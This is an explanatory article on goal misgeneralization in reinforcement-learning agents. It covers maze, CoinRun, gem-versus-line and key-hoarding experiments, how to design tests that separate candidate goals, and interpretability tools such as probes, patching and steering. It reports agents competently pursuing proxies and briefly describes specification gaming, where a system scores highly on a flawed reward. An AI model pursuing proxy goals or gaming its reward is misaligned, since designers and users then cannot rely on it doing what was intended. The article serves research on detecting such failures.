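# Testing which proxy an agent pursues, with behavioural and interpretability evidence

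## Why training can leave an agent's goal undetermined

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a scoring rule gives it a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to reward become more likely. The designers choose the reward, but that choice may not determine the agent's goal, because an agent could earn the same reward in every training situation by pursuing either of two different goals.

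The usual example comes from Procgen, a set of simple video games whose levels a program generates afresh each time. In one game, a mouse must find the only piece of cheese in a maze (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). The cheese normally lies at a random spot, but *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) put it in the top-right corner of every training maze. Reaching the cheese and reaching the corner therefore took the same moves and earned the same reward. When the researchers later moved the cheese, the mouse still ran to the corner.

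Anyone examining an agent like this has to determine what it is pursuing and, when it does something its designers did not want, what kind of failure that is.

### The maze task and its two goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) later analysed the internals of one of these agents and describes its training setup. At each step the agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel colour image of the maze and either moves in one of four directions or stays put. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the run. Training covered 100,000 mazes and 200 million steps. Langosco and colleagues also discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so cheese reached after 100 steps is worth about 9.05. Shorter routes therefore earn more.

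The agent's policy is its rule for assigning a probability to each action based on what it observes. Here the policy is a neural network with 3.5 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The training distribution is the range of situations that training draws on and how often each one occurs. The intended goal is what the designers want the agent to pursue, in this case the cheese. A proxy, such as the corner, is something that is correlated with the intended goal in training but may not be elsewhere.

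The match between the two goals need not be perfect. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks, and for the nth network they placed the cheese at random within the top-right n × n squares. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the fifth network. In its training mazes, a mouse that went to the corner tile and stopped would usually miss the cheese, but a mouse that headed for the top right and picked up any cheese nearby would lose very little reward.

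*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on how much an agent loses in training by pursuing a proxy, using the same mouse and cheese as its illustration. A maze is distinguishing if pursuing the proxy there scores badly on the intended goal. Scores are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and α is the share of distinguishing mazes in training. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 in a distinguishing maze and nothing in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. If one maze in a hundred is distinguishing, the loss is at most 0.01, and since real training stops at a policy that is only approximately the best, it may well stop at this one. If the share of distinguishing mazes then rises to β after training, and ignoring the cheese loses more than C in each of them, the average loss exceeds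 β × C. With β at 0.9 and C at 0.5, that is more than 0.45. The theorem establishes that training can end this way, but not how likely it is to do so.

The same ambiguity arises without a maze or a neural network. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical assistant that learns to book flights from the past choices of a user, Alice. It looks for three weights, on cost, stops and night travel, that give the flights Alice chose the highest scores. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, stops most of all. She once chose a non-stop night flight with a cost of 7 over a night flight with one stop and a cost of 4, and a day flight with one stop and a cost of 8. Under her weights, the three flights score −10, −12 and −13, so her choice scores highest. Under weights of 1, −5 and 2, they score 9, 1 and 3, and her choice still scores highest.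 Her only other recorded choice also fits both sets of weights. An assistant that settles on the second set matches every example it was given but will book expensive night flights.

When the reward does not determine which goal an agent learns, Shah and colleagues attribute the outcome to chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters, and to inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to find some solutions more readily than others. Chance alone can be enough to change the goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 maze agents to reach a yellow line and varied only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the selection of mazes. When offered a green line and a yellow gem, many of the agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem.

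A trained agent still usually has definite preferences between goals, even though the reward function does not reveal them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents on mazes that each contained one goal object, then tested them on mazes with two, a choice that training had not constrained. For each agent, they gave every object a single score. These scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

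### Three kinds of failure

Capability failure occurs when an agent cannot do the task. Shah and colleagues contrast this with a worse failure, in which the agent remains capable. Their agent must visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and in training it shares the world with an expert bot that visits them correctly. When the researchers flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the edge of the map and does nothing coherent. When they leave its view alone but replace the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully avoids obstacles, follows the bot, and is penalised repeatedly, doing worse than an agent acting at random. The reward was correct throughout, and the agent could see the penalties.

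The second case is goal misgeneralization: competently pursuing an unintended goal in new situations although the training reward was correct. For Langosco and colleagues it occurs when an agent earns low reward in a new environment because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". To make "appears to optimize" exact, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent took. One explanation is that something with a goal produced it:

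p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

The probability that an agent would take path τ, p_agt(τ), is a weighted sum over candidate reward functions R. Each term is p_agt(τ | R), the probability that an agent pursuing R would take that path, weighted by η_agt(R), how plausible R was beforehand. The rival explanation is that the path came from a "device", a fixed rule for reacting to inputs without a goal. Its probability, p_dev(τ), is a weighted sum of the same form over possible devices. Goal misgeneralization then means that test reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average.

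The definition was tested on artificial paths through a 20 × 20 grid. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location were classed as goal-directed with probability 0.9999. Paths that wandered at random unless they crossed a memorised route scored 0.07. Both results are correct, but the method is hard to apply to rich environments, where a useful list of candidate goals is difficult to write down and the sums quickly become too large to compute.

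Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without using probabilities, and their definition also covers systems that were not trained by reinforcement learning. A model is capable of a task in some setting if it needs little tuning to do the task well there, compared with learning from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view that behaviour, without any tuning, as doing well at that goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model is capable of the intended goal in the new setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. Langosco and colleagues do not require the model to be capable of the intended goal. Their definition therefore includes a mouse that runs efficiently to the corner because it cannot recognise cheese anywhere else, whereas Shah and colleagues' definition includes it only if a little tuning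 would get it to the cheese.

In specification gaming, unlike goal misgeneralization, the reward or objective is itself flawed, and the agent scores highly on it without doing what the designers intended. Suppose a designer wanted the mouse to find the cheese but wrote a reward for reaching the top-right corner. A mouse that ran past the cheese to the corner would earn the full reward. In the real experiment the reward was for the cheese, so the same run earns nothing. The mouse moves the same way in both cases, so you can't tell which failure you have without knowing how the training reward would score the run. Langosco and colleagues also distinguish the two by whether the agent scores well on the reward function (gaming) or poorly (misgeneralization).

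Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives: the one the designers intend, the one they specify, and the one that best describes what the system does. A gap between the intended and specified objectives produces specification gaming, while a gap between the specified objective and the system's behaviour produces goal misgeneralization. Both gaps can occur in the same system, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes, and the failure is then harder to classify.

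Whether an agent fails because it is clumsy or because it has the wrong goal matters because the remedies differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans ahead using two learned models, one of how the world responds to its actions and one of which outcomes are good. If the agent is merely clumsy, improving the first model should help. If the second model is biased, the same improvement could make matters worse, since the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

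### When a proxy can take over

Langosco and colleagues propose two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, the training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust capabilities. Otherwise the agent tends to memorise sequences of actions that fail in new environments, which is a capability failure. Second, there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not in the new environment. This condition follows because the agent earned high reward in training, so whatever it was pursuing there must have correlated with the reward.

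The first condition does not imply that varied training is safe. In the maze example, a mouse trained on 100,000 different layouts learns a great deal about walls and dead ends, but if the cheese is always in the same corner, it learns nothing about whether to prefer cheese or corners.

An agent can also learn a proxy that matches the reward imperfectly during training. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent earns reward for collecting apples and loses it when monsters catch it. It can also collect shields, which protect it from monsters but earn no reward. The researchers trained one agent on runs of only 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always present and shields are useful. The agent collected some apples in training, so it had evidence that apples earned reward. On runs of 200 steps, it still kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense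 of apples.

The two conditions are not sufficient, and Langosco and colleagues call them weak because almost any real task needs varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. Whether an agent learns the proxy then depends mostly on inductive bias, and they give two reasons to expect this bias to favour the proxy. First, a proxy may rest on features that are simpler than those of the intended goal, or that suit the network better. For instance, a mouse can head up and to the right without knowing what cheese looks like. Second, a proxy may be denser, meaning that the agent encounters it more often and so gets more frequent feedback. Langosco and colleagues suggest this as one reason why an agent rewarded only for opening chests learned to hoard keys. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced creatures that care more about food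 and love.

### Activations, probes, patching and steering

Both an agent's behaviour and its network provide evidence about which goal it has learnt. Examining the network can reveal differences that don't show in behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models with identical inputs and outputs may carry out radically different computations.

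A neural network works in layers. The maze network receives the picture of the maze as numbers, each layer computes new numbers from those before it, and the last layer gives the probability of each action. The numbers in between are called activations, and they change with every picture, while the network's parameters stay fixed once training ends. In a network that processes images, the activations are arranged in channels. A channel is a grid laid over the picture, and each number in it measures how strongly some learned pattern is present at that place. About halfway through, the maze network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations.

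A probe is a small classifier that predicts a given fact from a network's activations. To build one for the maze, a researcher would run the network on a few thousand mazes, save the activations, label each set by whether the cheese was in the left half, fit a simple statistical model to most of them and test it on the rest. If the probe does well, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations rather than causes.

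Activation patching tests which activations cause a model's behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence while overwriting some chosen activations with the saved ones. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", those activations carry information about which landmark is in question. In the maze, the two inputs can be mazes with the cheese in different places, and the experimenter observes where the mouse goes. Mini and colleagues call this resampling. Patching may have no effect even on a part of the network that matters, because another part can do the same job.

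Steering also intervenes while the network runs, but the researcher chooses the change instead of copying activations wholesale from another run. The researcher can overwrite a single activation by hand, or add a steering vector v to a set of activations a, giving a + αv, where the number α (unrelated to the share of mazes above) sets the strength and direction of the push. Researchers often compute v by subtracting the activations on one input from those on another, such as the same maze with and without cheese. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes such interventions as among the most direct tests of whether a feature influences the output or merely accompanies it.

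These tools can be used to look for a goal representation, which is internal activity that carries information about a target and also affects the agent's pursuit of it. Probes test only whether the activity carries that information, so patching and steering are needed to test whether it affects the pursuit. An agent may have a goal without a goal representation, since Shah and colleagues' definition of a goal does not require one. For example, a mouse could reliably run to the corner out of a habit of turning up and right wherever the walls allow, without representing the corner internally.

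## Building environments where the candidate goals conflict

To find out which goal an agent has learned, researchers can run it, without further training, in environments where its possible goals require different actions. This is called a decorrelation test, and it can be as simple as moving the cheese away from the corner. But the result is easy to misread. The mouse may miss the cheese because the new maze is too hard, or reach it only because it lay on the way to the corner. A careful researcher therefore lists the candidate goals, finds environments that separate them, keeps the difficulty constant, adds control environments, calculates how often the agent would succeed by chance, and writes down predictions before running anything.

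### Candidate goals and distinguishing environments

The list should contain every goal the researcher can think of that would have earned high reward in training. For a mouse that always found its cheese in the top-right corner, these include reaching the cheese, reaching the corner, and going up or right wherever the walls allow. Each goal has to be specific enough to predict a path. "The top right" is too vague because it could describe either a mouse that would make a long detour to the corner or one that would run into the nearest dead end in that direction.

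Langosco and colleagues ran into this problem with CoinRun, another Procgen game, in which the agent runs past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. Both "move right" and "go to the wall" explain this behaviour, and separating them took a further test with a wall the agent could pass through.

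The next step is to find environments where the listed goals conflict. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give an exact definition. Let V(π) be the true return of a policy π in some maze, meaning its average score by the intended goal. The maze is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. It is distinguishing, by a margin C, if at least one policy that is best for the proxy has

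V(π) < max V − C

where max V is the highest true return any policy can get there.

The "at least one policy" condition is enough for their theorems but too weak for a test. Suppose the cheese blocks the only route to the corner, and reaching the cheese ends the run. No policy can reach the corner, so all policies, including standing still, tie for best at the corner goal. Standing still earns no cheese, so the maze counts as distinguishing. But a mouse running for the corner would bump into the cheese and appear to have been seeking it. A test needs an environment where the researcher expects a different path under each goal.

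In the Procgen maze this is easy to check. The game builds its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two squares. The routes to the cheese and to the corner therefore start out the same and usually fork, at a point Mini and colleagues call the decision square. If a maze has no decision square, the mouse's path through it is no evidence for either goal.

### Three mazes for three goals

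We can compare the three candidates above using three made-up mazes. In each, the mouse starts halfway up the left side. In maze 1, the cheese is at the bottom right, and a passage leads up and right from the mouse to the top-right corner. In maze 2, the cheese is in the top-right corner, but the passage leading up and right from the mouse is a dead end, and the only route to the corner starts by going down. Maze 3 has the same walls as maze 2, but the cheese is at the end of the dead end.

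| Goal | Maze 1 | Maze 2 | Maze 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Goes down to the cheese | Takes the detour to the corner | Enters the dead end |
| Corner | Goes to the corner | Takes the detour to the corner | Takes the detour to the corner |
| Up and right | Goes to the corner | Enters the dead end | Enters the dead end |
| Pairs separated | Cheese from corner; cheese from up and right | Up and right from cheese; up and right from corner | Corner from cheese; corner from up and right |

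No single maze separates all three pairs of candidate goals, but any two mazes together do. Maze 1 resembles what a researcher would get by only moving the cheese. A mouse that runs to the corner there is not pursuing the cheese, but it may be pursuing the corner or just turning up and right.

The third maze is still worth running because it helps reveal when the mouse's goal is missing from the list. If the mouse always ends up in one of the two expected places, there are eight possible patterns of results across the three mazes, and only three of them match a row of the table. For example, a mouse that goes down to the cheese in maze 1 but enters the dead end in maze 2 matches no row, so either it got lost or its goal is missing from the list. With only two mazes, three of the four possible patterns match a row, so a missing goal is much more likely to be mistaken for a listed one. Missing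 goals are a real danger, and Mini and colleagues acknowledged that their own choice between cheese and corner left out other possibilities.

### Difficulty, ability and luck

If the test mazes are harder than the training mazes, an agent may score low for reasons unrelated to its goals. The test mazes can also be easier. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a simplified version of the corner maze by placing walls at random, which sometimes cuts the cheese off completely. This happened in about 18% of mazes with the cheese in the corner, where two walls are enough to block it, but in only about 7% of mazes with the cheese at a random spot. A perfect mouse would therefore reach the cheese in about 82% of the first kind and 93% of the second, so comparing raw scores would underestimate how much moving the cheese had hurt an imperfect mouse.

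The cleanest remedy is to change one thing at a time. In one experiment, the same researchers kept the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed and made 122 mazes that differed only in where the cheese was. They ran each agent in all of them and coloured each square by the agent's average score when the cheese was there. Agents that had seen more distinguishing mazes in training generally coped with more cheese positions, but some still did badly when the cheese was in certain isolated squares. A single average over random mazes would have hidden these failures. The difficulty still varies a little between mazes, because some squares are further from the mouse.

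Control environments show whether the agent is competent. They should be about as hard as the test environments, but with the candidate goals in agreement. For the mouse, that means new mazes with the cheese in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that their agents did well in such mazes even when they did badly with the cheese elsewhere. They also measured proxy return, the agent's score by the proxy, on the distinguishing mazes. Agents with a low true return there had a high proxy return, so the mice that missed the cheese were mostly reaching the corner rather than getting lost.

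This kind of control shows that the mouse can reach the top-right corner, but not that it can reach the bottom left. One way to address this is to run a second agent, trained on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, on the test mazes. If the second agent reaches the cheese and the first doesn't, a network of that kind can solve the mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used agents like this to estimate the best score one could expect.

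Experimenters also need to count runs in which the agent reaches neither object. Suppose an agent faces a gem and a line 100 times, and reaches the gem in 5 runs, the line in 1 and neither in 94. It reaches the gem in 83% of the runs where it reaches an object, but this isn't a strong preference, because it rarely reaches either one. Brown and Young recorded "neither" as a separate outcome whenever the agent reached no object within 200 steps, and included it when they scored each agent's preferences.

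Then there is luck. In a maze with one route between any two squares, a mouse heading for the corner collects the cheese whenever the cheese lies on its route. If the cheese is equally likely to be on any of 100 squares and 20 of them are on that route, a mouse that ignores cheese will still get it 20% of the time. Let b be this accidental rate and q the rate the researcher observes. If the agent truly pursues the target in a share w of runs, always reaches it in those, and ignores it in the rest, then

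q = w + (1 − w)b, so w = (q − b) / (1 − b)

If b is 20%, an observed rate of 60% means that the mouse pursued the cheese in half the runs, and an observed rate of 20% means that it never did. A real agent's runs may not divide so neatly into two kinds, but an observed rate still means little without b.

Where the route is harder to predict, the researcher can measure b by making the target invisible. Langosco and colleagues did this in CoinRun, counting how often an agent ran into a coin it could not see. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed a visible coin less often than this baseline implied. The coin therefore seems to have attracted them somewhat, although they appeared to ignore it.

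The last step before running the test is to record predictions, because afterwards it is easy to find a goal that fits whatever the agent did. If the mouse stopped in a dead end, for example, one could conclude that it likes dead ends. Alexander Turner, who led the team that analysed the maze network and posts as TurnTrout, reports that each member recorded predictions separately throughout the project, to limit hindsight bias and to notice when a result was surprising. The team also published its questions, such as what the mouse would do with cheese outside its training region, and invited readers to post their answers before looking at anyone else's.

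### Corners, gems and keys

The three maze tests by Langosco and colleagues each separate a different kind of goal pair. The corner maze separates an object, the cheese, from a place, the corner. The mouse runs to the corner, which rules out the cheese as its only goal. Like maze 1 above, however, this test doesn't distinguish the goal of reaching the corner from the goal of moving up and right.

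The researchers also tested the agents trained with the cheese in top-right regions of different sizes, from 1 to 16, on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but agents kept using location as a proxy unless the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. When the region is small, a mouse that heads for the top right and picks up any cheese nearby loses little reward, which would explain why moderate variation in the cheese's position had so little effect.

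Part of the improvement also has a simpler explanation. Procgen mazes range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares, so a region of size 16 completely covers the smaller mazes, and the test no longer contains anything new in those mazes.

How often and how far the cheese moves from the corner during training both matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the cheese in the corner in most training mazes. In the rest, they varied the size of the region where it could appear. Agents given standard training did badly on the test regardless of the region's size.

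The second test removes location as a candidate goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, both also placed at random. The gem matches the training target in colour and the line matches it in shape. Excluding cases where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 runs. The usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% interval of roughly 83% to 95%, so chance alone can't explain the result. They concluded that the agent had generalised by colour rather than shape. This is goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to pursue lines rather than yellow things.

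In the third test, a mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Only opening chests earns reward, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest, and a mouse that pursued keys for their own sake would have done well. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The mouse still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen.

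Counting the mouse's keys is more informative than measuring its true return, which barely drops when the mouse collects useless keys, unless the run times out. Rewards shrink by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a mouse that spends 40 steps on useless keys before opening its last chest still gets 0.999⁴⁰, or about 96%, of the reward it would have got for that chest. In their own version of the game, with ten keys and three chests in the test mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tracked the average number of keys the mouse was carrying, since more than three could never be useful.

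A short detour for a spare key can save time later, so even a mouse whose only goal is to open chests will sometimes carry more than one key. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a program to compare 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests to find the best possible score for a maze. Most test designers won't be able to do this and will have to settle for environments where the two goals mostly conflict.

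*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar test on a language model that moves through a grid. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. The experimenters then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, and compared the model's paths with and without the key. The paths overlapped little, so the key still influenced the model. This may be far from having keys as a goal, because language models often learn from their training text that keys in games are for picking up, and the model could reasonably collect one in case it proved useful.

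### The colour preference that came from a colour channel

The gem test doesn't cleanly separate colour from shape, because the agent often can't see the objects properly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found this when they tried to reproduce the test. The game draws its picture at 512 × 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 × 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 mazes, shrinking made the line vanish about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. What remained was one to four coloured pixels, too few to show much shape.

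The observed 89% should therefore be compared with 65%, not 50%. Suppose an agent has no preference and goes to whichever object it can see, choosing at random when it sees both or neither. If the two objects vanish independently, both are visible in 40% of mazes, only the gem in another 40%, only the line in 10%, and neither in the last 10%. The agent would then end up at the gem in 20 + 40 + 5 = 65% of runs, still well below the observed 89%.

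Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler version. They used 5 × 5 mazes, where both shapes stayed visible, and redrew the objects in pure colours. They also removed dead ends, so an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training one agent took about 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, and they trained more than 1,000 agents.

Average run length served as the check on ability. A trained agent took about 4 steps, while one moving at random took about 96. Agents also stepped on an invisible object by chance on the way to a visible one about 20% of the time. An agent that pursued only the gem would therefore reach it first in about 80% of runs, so 80% counted as a full preference.

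Their first agent reproduced the original result, as did most of the first 100. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, these agents strongly preferred the gem. Several of the 100 had no preference, although they navigated well. An agent that generalises by colour should also prefer the yellow gem to a green line, yet many agents preferred the green line.

This happens because the agent receives the picture as three grids of numbers, called colour channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line is bright in the red and green channels and dark in the blue one. An agent can therefore find yellow lines in training using only the red channel or only the green one, and the reward favours neither.

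An agent that relies on the green colour channel can appear to prefer either colour or shape, depending on the test. On a black background, it can see a yellow gem but not a red line, so it goes to the gem and appears to prefer yellow. If a green line replaces the red one, the agent sees two bright objects. The line looks exactly like its training target, so it takes the line and appears to prefer shape.

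The gem test separated two goals, but it did not separate "pursue yellow things" from "pursue whatever is bright in the green channel". An agent with either goal would choose the gem over the red line, and only the first goal was on the list of candidates.

To test the new explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the textured backgrounds, which have colours of their own, with plain black ones. The results for red and green lines became much more alike. They then offered agents a red line and a green line, which differ in colour channel but not in shape. The agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference, as one would expect if some had learned to use both channels. An agent's choice in this test also helped predict whether it would take the yellow gem over the red line, accounting for 56% of the variation between agents.

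That is good evidence that the channels matter, but it leaves 44% of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape. The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line, visible in only one channel, on a black background, and expected no misgeneralization. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, both bright in that channel, about half pursued the line and half the gem. The researchers say they cannot explain this.

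Other experiments suggest that the way a target appears in the input can affect which goal an agent learns. In one game that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, the cheese sits on a dish during most of training, and the mouse sees the maze as a stack of yes-or-no grids. One grid marks the cheese and six identical grids mark the dish. The researchers added the copies to bias learning towards the dish. With one grid for each object, standard training was fairly good at producing mice that went for the cheese, even when few training mazes separated the cheese from the dish. It did much worse with the extra dish grids.

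Brown and Young got the opposite result, with shape usually mattering more than colour in their mazes. They used 24 objects in four colours and six shapes, and ran each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs. Crosses had the strongest influence of any feature, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. Whether a maze agent prefers colour or shape therefore depends on the particular colours and shapes, how large they appear, and what is behind them.

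### How many agents to train

The 102 runs behind the 89% figure measure how consistently one agent chooses the gem, not whether another agent trained the same way from a different random seed would do the same. Langosco and colleagues repeated the training with several seeds and report consistent behaviour, but a few seeds are only enough to reveal common alternatives. Even if ten out of ten agents prefer the gem, up to 26% of agents trained this way could have a different preference, at 95% confidence.

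Agents occasionally generalise differently from others trained on the same task. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, changing only the seed, and gave each one 11 choices between two objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another had learned the original task like the rest but did worse than random movement when both objects were lines visible in only a single channel.

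If a behaviour appears in one agent in 512, a study of 100 agents has an 82% chance of missing it. Researchers would need to train about 1,530 agents to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That would take around 1,000 hours of processor time in the simplified maze and about 61,000 in the original one. The 1 in 512 figure is only a rough guide to how common such behaviour is, because each oddity came from a single agent and the researchers found them by searching through many measurements for anything unusual.

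The number of agents needed depends on the claim. Someone about to use a particular agent can find out what it pursues by running it repeatedly and ignoring the others, but a claim that a training method produces agents with a certain goal requires many agents. Brown and Young trained 298 agents, only one for each sequence of training goals, and argue that the symmetries between the sequences largely substitute for repeated seeds. This is reasonable for their averages, such as the greater influence of shape, but much less so for their results on any single sequence.

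## Telling inability, a single proxy and several goals apart

A mouse that misses the cheese in a test maze may be lost, may always head for the corner, or may pursue cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. A few average scores will often distinguish a lost mouse from one that always heads for the corner. Recognising a mouse with several goals requires checking which mazes it fails in.

### Scoring the same run by two goals

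The simplest method uses three average returns. The true and proxy returns come from the same runs in mazes that distinguish the goals, and the control return comes from mazes where the goals agree. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of the corner maze, the mouse scores 1 on the intended goal for reaching the cheese and 1 on the proxy goal the first time it enters the corner. Training uses only the cheese score, and the researchers calculate the proxy score afterwards from the mouse's path.

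| Control return | True return | Proxy return | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | The agent pursues the intended goal |
| High | Low | High | It pursues the proxy, or something close to it |
| High | Low | Low | It can't cope with the test mazes, or its goal is missing from the list |
| High | Middling | Middling | It has several goals, or it sometimes gets lost |
| High | High | High | It can satisfy both goals in one run, so the mazes don't separate them |
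| Low | Any | Any | It can't do the task even where the goals agree |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues interpret the second row as goal misgeneralization. Agents given standard training fitted that row in the corner game until about 10% of their training mazes were distinguishing. In the game where the cheese usually sits on a dish, about 1% was enough to prevent the misgeneralization.

Langosco and colleagues measured ability and goals on separate sets of CoinRun levels. On levels like those used in training, they counted how often the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end. On levels with the coin moved, they counted how often it missed the coin and still got to the end, so an agent that ran into an enemy halfway through wasn't counted as a case of goal misgeneralization. The number of such cases fell sharply when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed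 coin.

Averages can hide the difference between a clumsy agent and one with two goals. Suppose two mice each run in 100 distinguishing mazes. Mouse A reaches only the cheese in 50 mazes and only the corner in the other 50. Mouse B visits the corner and then the cheese in 50 mazes, and gets lost in the other 50. Their average scores are the same, since each reaches the cheese in half the mazes and the corner in half, but mouse A seems to have two goals and mouse B has trouble with certain mazes. The researcher can tell them apart by counting how many runs reached the cheese alone, the corner alone, both or neither.

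Some mazes also lower an agent's average return because the cheese is far away or walled off. Regret, the best return possible in a maze minus the return the agent got, removes much of this effect. If the shortest route to the cheese is d steps, the best return is γ^(d−1), where γ is the factor by which rewards shrink at each step. With γ at 0.99 and a shortest route of 21 steps, the best return is about 0.82. A mouse that takes 31 steps has a regret of about 0.08, while one that ignores the cheese has a regret of about 0.82. If walls cut off the cheese, no agent can earn any return, so the regret is zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used regret to choose training mazes, but it also works for scoring if a program can find the shortest route.

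An agent with a high control return may still be unable to handle whatever is new in the test. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore measured ability in the test itself, using each agent's average run length, and plotted it against the agent's preference between two objects. One agent, trained to reach a white line, lost much of its ability when the maze contained two white lines. It had seen thousands of white lines in training but never two at once. If one of the lines had been yellow, a researcher might have mistaken this loss of ability for indecision between colours.

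Run length can also mislead. An agent that takes 4 steps in most mazes and gets stuck in the others could have an average of 200 steps and a median of 4. Ramanauskas and Şimşek rarely saw this, but both numbers are easy to report.

The researchers also found signs that some agents were avoiding an object. An agent that ignores the other object would reach the red line first in 80% of runs. Some agents trained on a red line exceeded that figure when the other object was a blue or green line, and they seem to have steered around the other line. The researchers suggest that these agents may have mistaken the other lines for walls. In a test that records only which object an agent reaches first, this avoidance would look like a strong preference for red.

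### Was there a goal at all?

The comparison of returns assumes that the researcher has already thought of the right proxy. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization starts from a broader question, which is whether the agent's path looks like the pursuit of any goal. It uses a method that Laurent Orseau, one of the co-authors, had published with others in 2018. The probability p_agt(τ) that something with a goal took the path τ is the weighted sum over candidate goals R given earlier. Its rival is the matching sum over devices d, the fixed rules for reacting to inputs:

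p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

The weights η_agt and η_dev are called priors.

To calculate these sums, the researchers used a 20 × 20 grid in which every goal is a square to reach and all goals start out equally plausible. An agent usually takes the best step towards its goal, but moves at random in a fraction ε of steps. The calculation averages over every ε from 0 to 1, so an agent can make mistakes and still count as goal-directed. A device chooses its move based only on the kind of cell ahead of it (empty, wall, start or goal). Its rule assigns one of four moves to each of these four kinds of cell, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible rules, all equally plausible at the start. Devices also move at random in a fraction ε of steps.

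The researchers then generated four types of path. The probabilities are tiny, so the researchers report them as negative logarithms, and a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Published probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
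| Wanders unless it crosses a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

If agents and devices are equally plausible beforehand, the probability that an agent produced the path is

p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)) = 1 / (1 + e^(A − D))

where A and D are the negative logarithms for the agent and the device. For the path to the goal's old place, A − D is 14.1 − 30 = −15.9. The agent explanation is then about 8 million times as probable as the device explanation, and the result is almost exactly 1. For the wandering path, A − D is 72 − 69 = 3, which gives 1 / (1 + 20.1), or about 0.047. The published 0.0674 corresponds to a difference of about 2.63, which is compatible with 72 and 69 after rounding.

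If each of the wandering path's 50 steps were chosen at random from four moves, the path would have a probability of 4⁻⁵⁰, with a negative natural logarithm of 69.3. The device explanation therefore does about as well as pure chance, and wins only because the agent explanation does slightly worse. The result is good evidence against a goal, but hardly any evidence that the agent was following a rule.

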